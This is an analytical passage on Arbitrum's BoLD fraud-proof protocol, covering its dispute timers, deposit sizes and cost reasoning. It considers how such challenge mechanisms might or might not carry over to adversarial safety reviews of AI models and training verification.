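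In Arbitrum's BoLD protocol, each claim has a timer that runs while nobody is contesting it, and a claim that goes unanswered for long enough wins. According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, every dispute ends within two challenge periods of 6.4 days each, plus two days in which a security council can intervene and a little time for computation. Adding attackers doesn't extend this limit.

The moves themselves take only a few hours, but the major networks of this type allow roughly seven days for a challenge. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) explains that this is because an attacker might block honest messages from reaching Ethereum, for up to about a week by the usual estimate. A safety review needs a similar allowance, so if the developer takes ten days to hand over the test logs, the critic's deadline should move by ten days too.

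The table compares the protocols when eight dishonest participants attack and a challenge period lasts a week. The figures come from Alvarez and colleagues, who designed BoLD, or follow from their formulas.

| Protocol | Longest delay | How the honest side's work grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrum's 2020 version | About 16 weeks | In proportion to the number of attackers |
| Tournament | 5 weeks | By one round when the attackers double |
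| Tournament in two stages, to save computing | At least 16 weeks | Faster than in a single stage |
| BoLD | 2 weeks | In proportion to the attackers' spending |

The drawback of BoLD's short delay is that the honest side may have to answer many attackers at once. In the review of the AI model, this would be like making the developer answer all 21 challenges in the same two days. Arbitrum can require this because computers do the answering and the attackers have to pay.

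### What the deposits are for

To post a claim, a participant must deposit 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, which was worth about $9.2 million at the price Arbitrum used when explaining the costs. The two narrower stages of a dispute require further deposits of 555 and 79 ether.

Arbitrum started from the cost of delay. In October 2024 people held about $3.4 billion in the part of the system that a dispute would freeze. If they could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, a week's delay would cost them

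$3.4 billion × 5% ÷ 52 ≈ $3.27 million

An attacker who makes a false claim should lose more money than the resulting delay costs others, so Arbitrum recommended a deposit above $3.7 million. It set the smaller deposits so that attackers must spend $6.46 for every dollar defenders spend, even when Ethereum's fees are very high. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would have been safer but would have required a deposit of a million ether.

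Honest participants get their deposits back. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* limits their additional reward to 1% of the deposits that dishonest participants lose, because if they received the whole amount, an attacker could play both sides and recover its own money. A safety rule that made the losing side compensate the winning one could fail in the same way if a developer secretly controlled one of its critics.

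The guarantee also depends on the honest side having enough money. Participants can pool their funds, but the feature that automates this wasn't yet available when Arbitrum wrote the FAQ. Arbitrum recommended keeping the approved list for Nova, a much smaller sister network, because deposits high enough to deter attackers would have been too large compared with the $46 million on Nova.

*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) offers another way to defend a claim with little money. The honest party starts with a few disputes and uses its winnings to pay the deposits for the next round, which has about twice as many disputes. Starting from one dispute, it could face 1,023 opponents in ten rounds. Large deposits may also be less necessary if challenges can be answered quickly. *Fraud Proof Protocols*, from Arbitrum's research forum, considers letting a claimant settle a challenge with a cryptographic proof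 that the referee can check quickly, and finds that this would need only a small deposit. In the model, too, 21 challenges would pose little risk to a developer who could answer each one in minutes.

### Where a safety dispute is different

These protocols work because the referee never makes a mistake about the last step. Ethereum can execute one instruction and get the same result as every honest participant. In a safety dispute, the last question might be whether a hacking puzzle predicts the ability to attack a power station, and competent judges can disagree about that. Under Arbitrum's 2020 rules, a participant was eliminated after one loss. Such a rule fails if the judge sometimes makes mistakes, as with repeated AI debates, because a sound claim will probably lose a dispute eventually.

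*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the halving method to disputes about neural network training. The referee finds the training step where two results first diverge and then the single operation responsible, using about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. But different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so two honest parties can get different results. Arun and colleagues had to write software that makes every chip use the same order, which added about 60% overhead to training and running a small language model.

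A regulator might use this method to check whether a developer trained a model on the data it described, if a second party could afford to repeat the training. The method wouldn't show whether the model is safe. *Refereed Learning* (2025), which also uses two competing parties and a weak referee, notes that the known protocols don't seem to apply directly to testing a model whose workings the referee can't see.

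Safety arguments also can't be split in half the way computations can. In a computation, both parties have already agreed on the program and the starting point, and the state after step 500,000 contains everything the later steps need. A developer and a reviewer may agree on every test result and still disagree about what the results show together, so there is no first point of disagreement to find. They may also disagree about which tests should count, which is like disagreeing about the program itself. Halving could help with narrower questions, such as where two records of the same test run begin to differ.

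Deposits are least suited to safety disputes. A participant in BoLD can run the computation, be certain that a claim is false, and count on getting its deposit back, but a safety reviewer usually has only a suspicion. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a flaw in the tests is hiding a dangerous ability. Under the 1% threshold, the regulator needs to hear about that doubt. But if she must prove the danger is real to get her deposit back, she can expect to lose it nine times out of ten.

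Under a fairer rule, challengers would get their deposit back for any specific challenge made in good faith, even if it turned out to be wrong, and lose it only if the judge found the challenge frivolous. The judge would then have to decide which challenges were frivolous, which the referee in a computing protocol never has to do. Alternatively, the developer could pay into a fund for independent reviewers before the review begins. The fund wouldn't deter a wealthy competitor from flooding the review with challenges, so the regulator would still need to limit their number.
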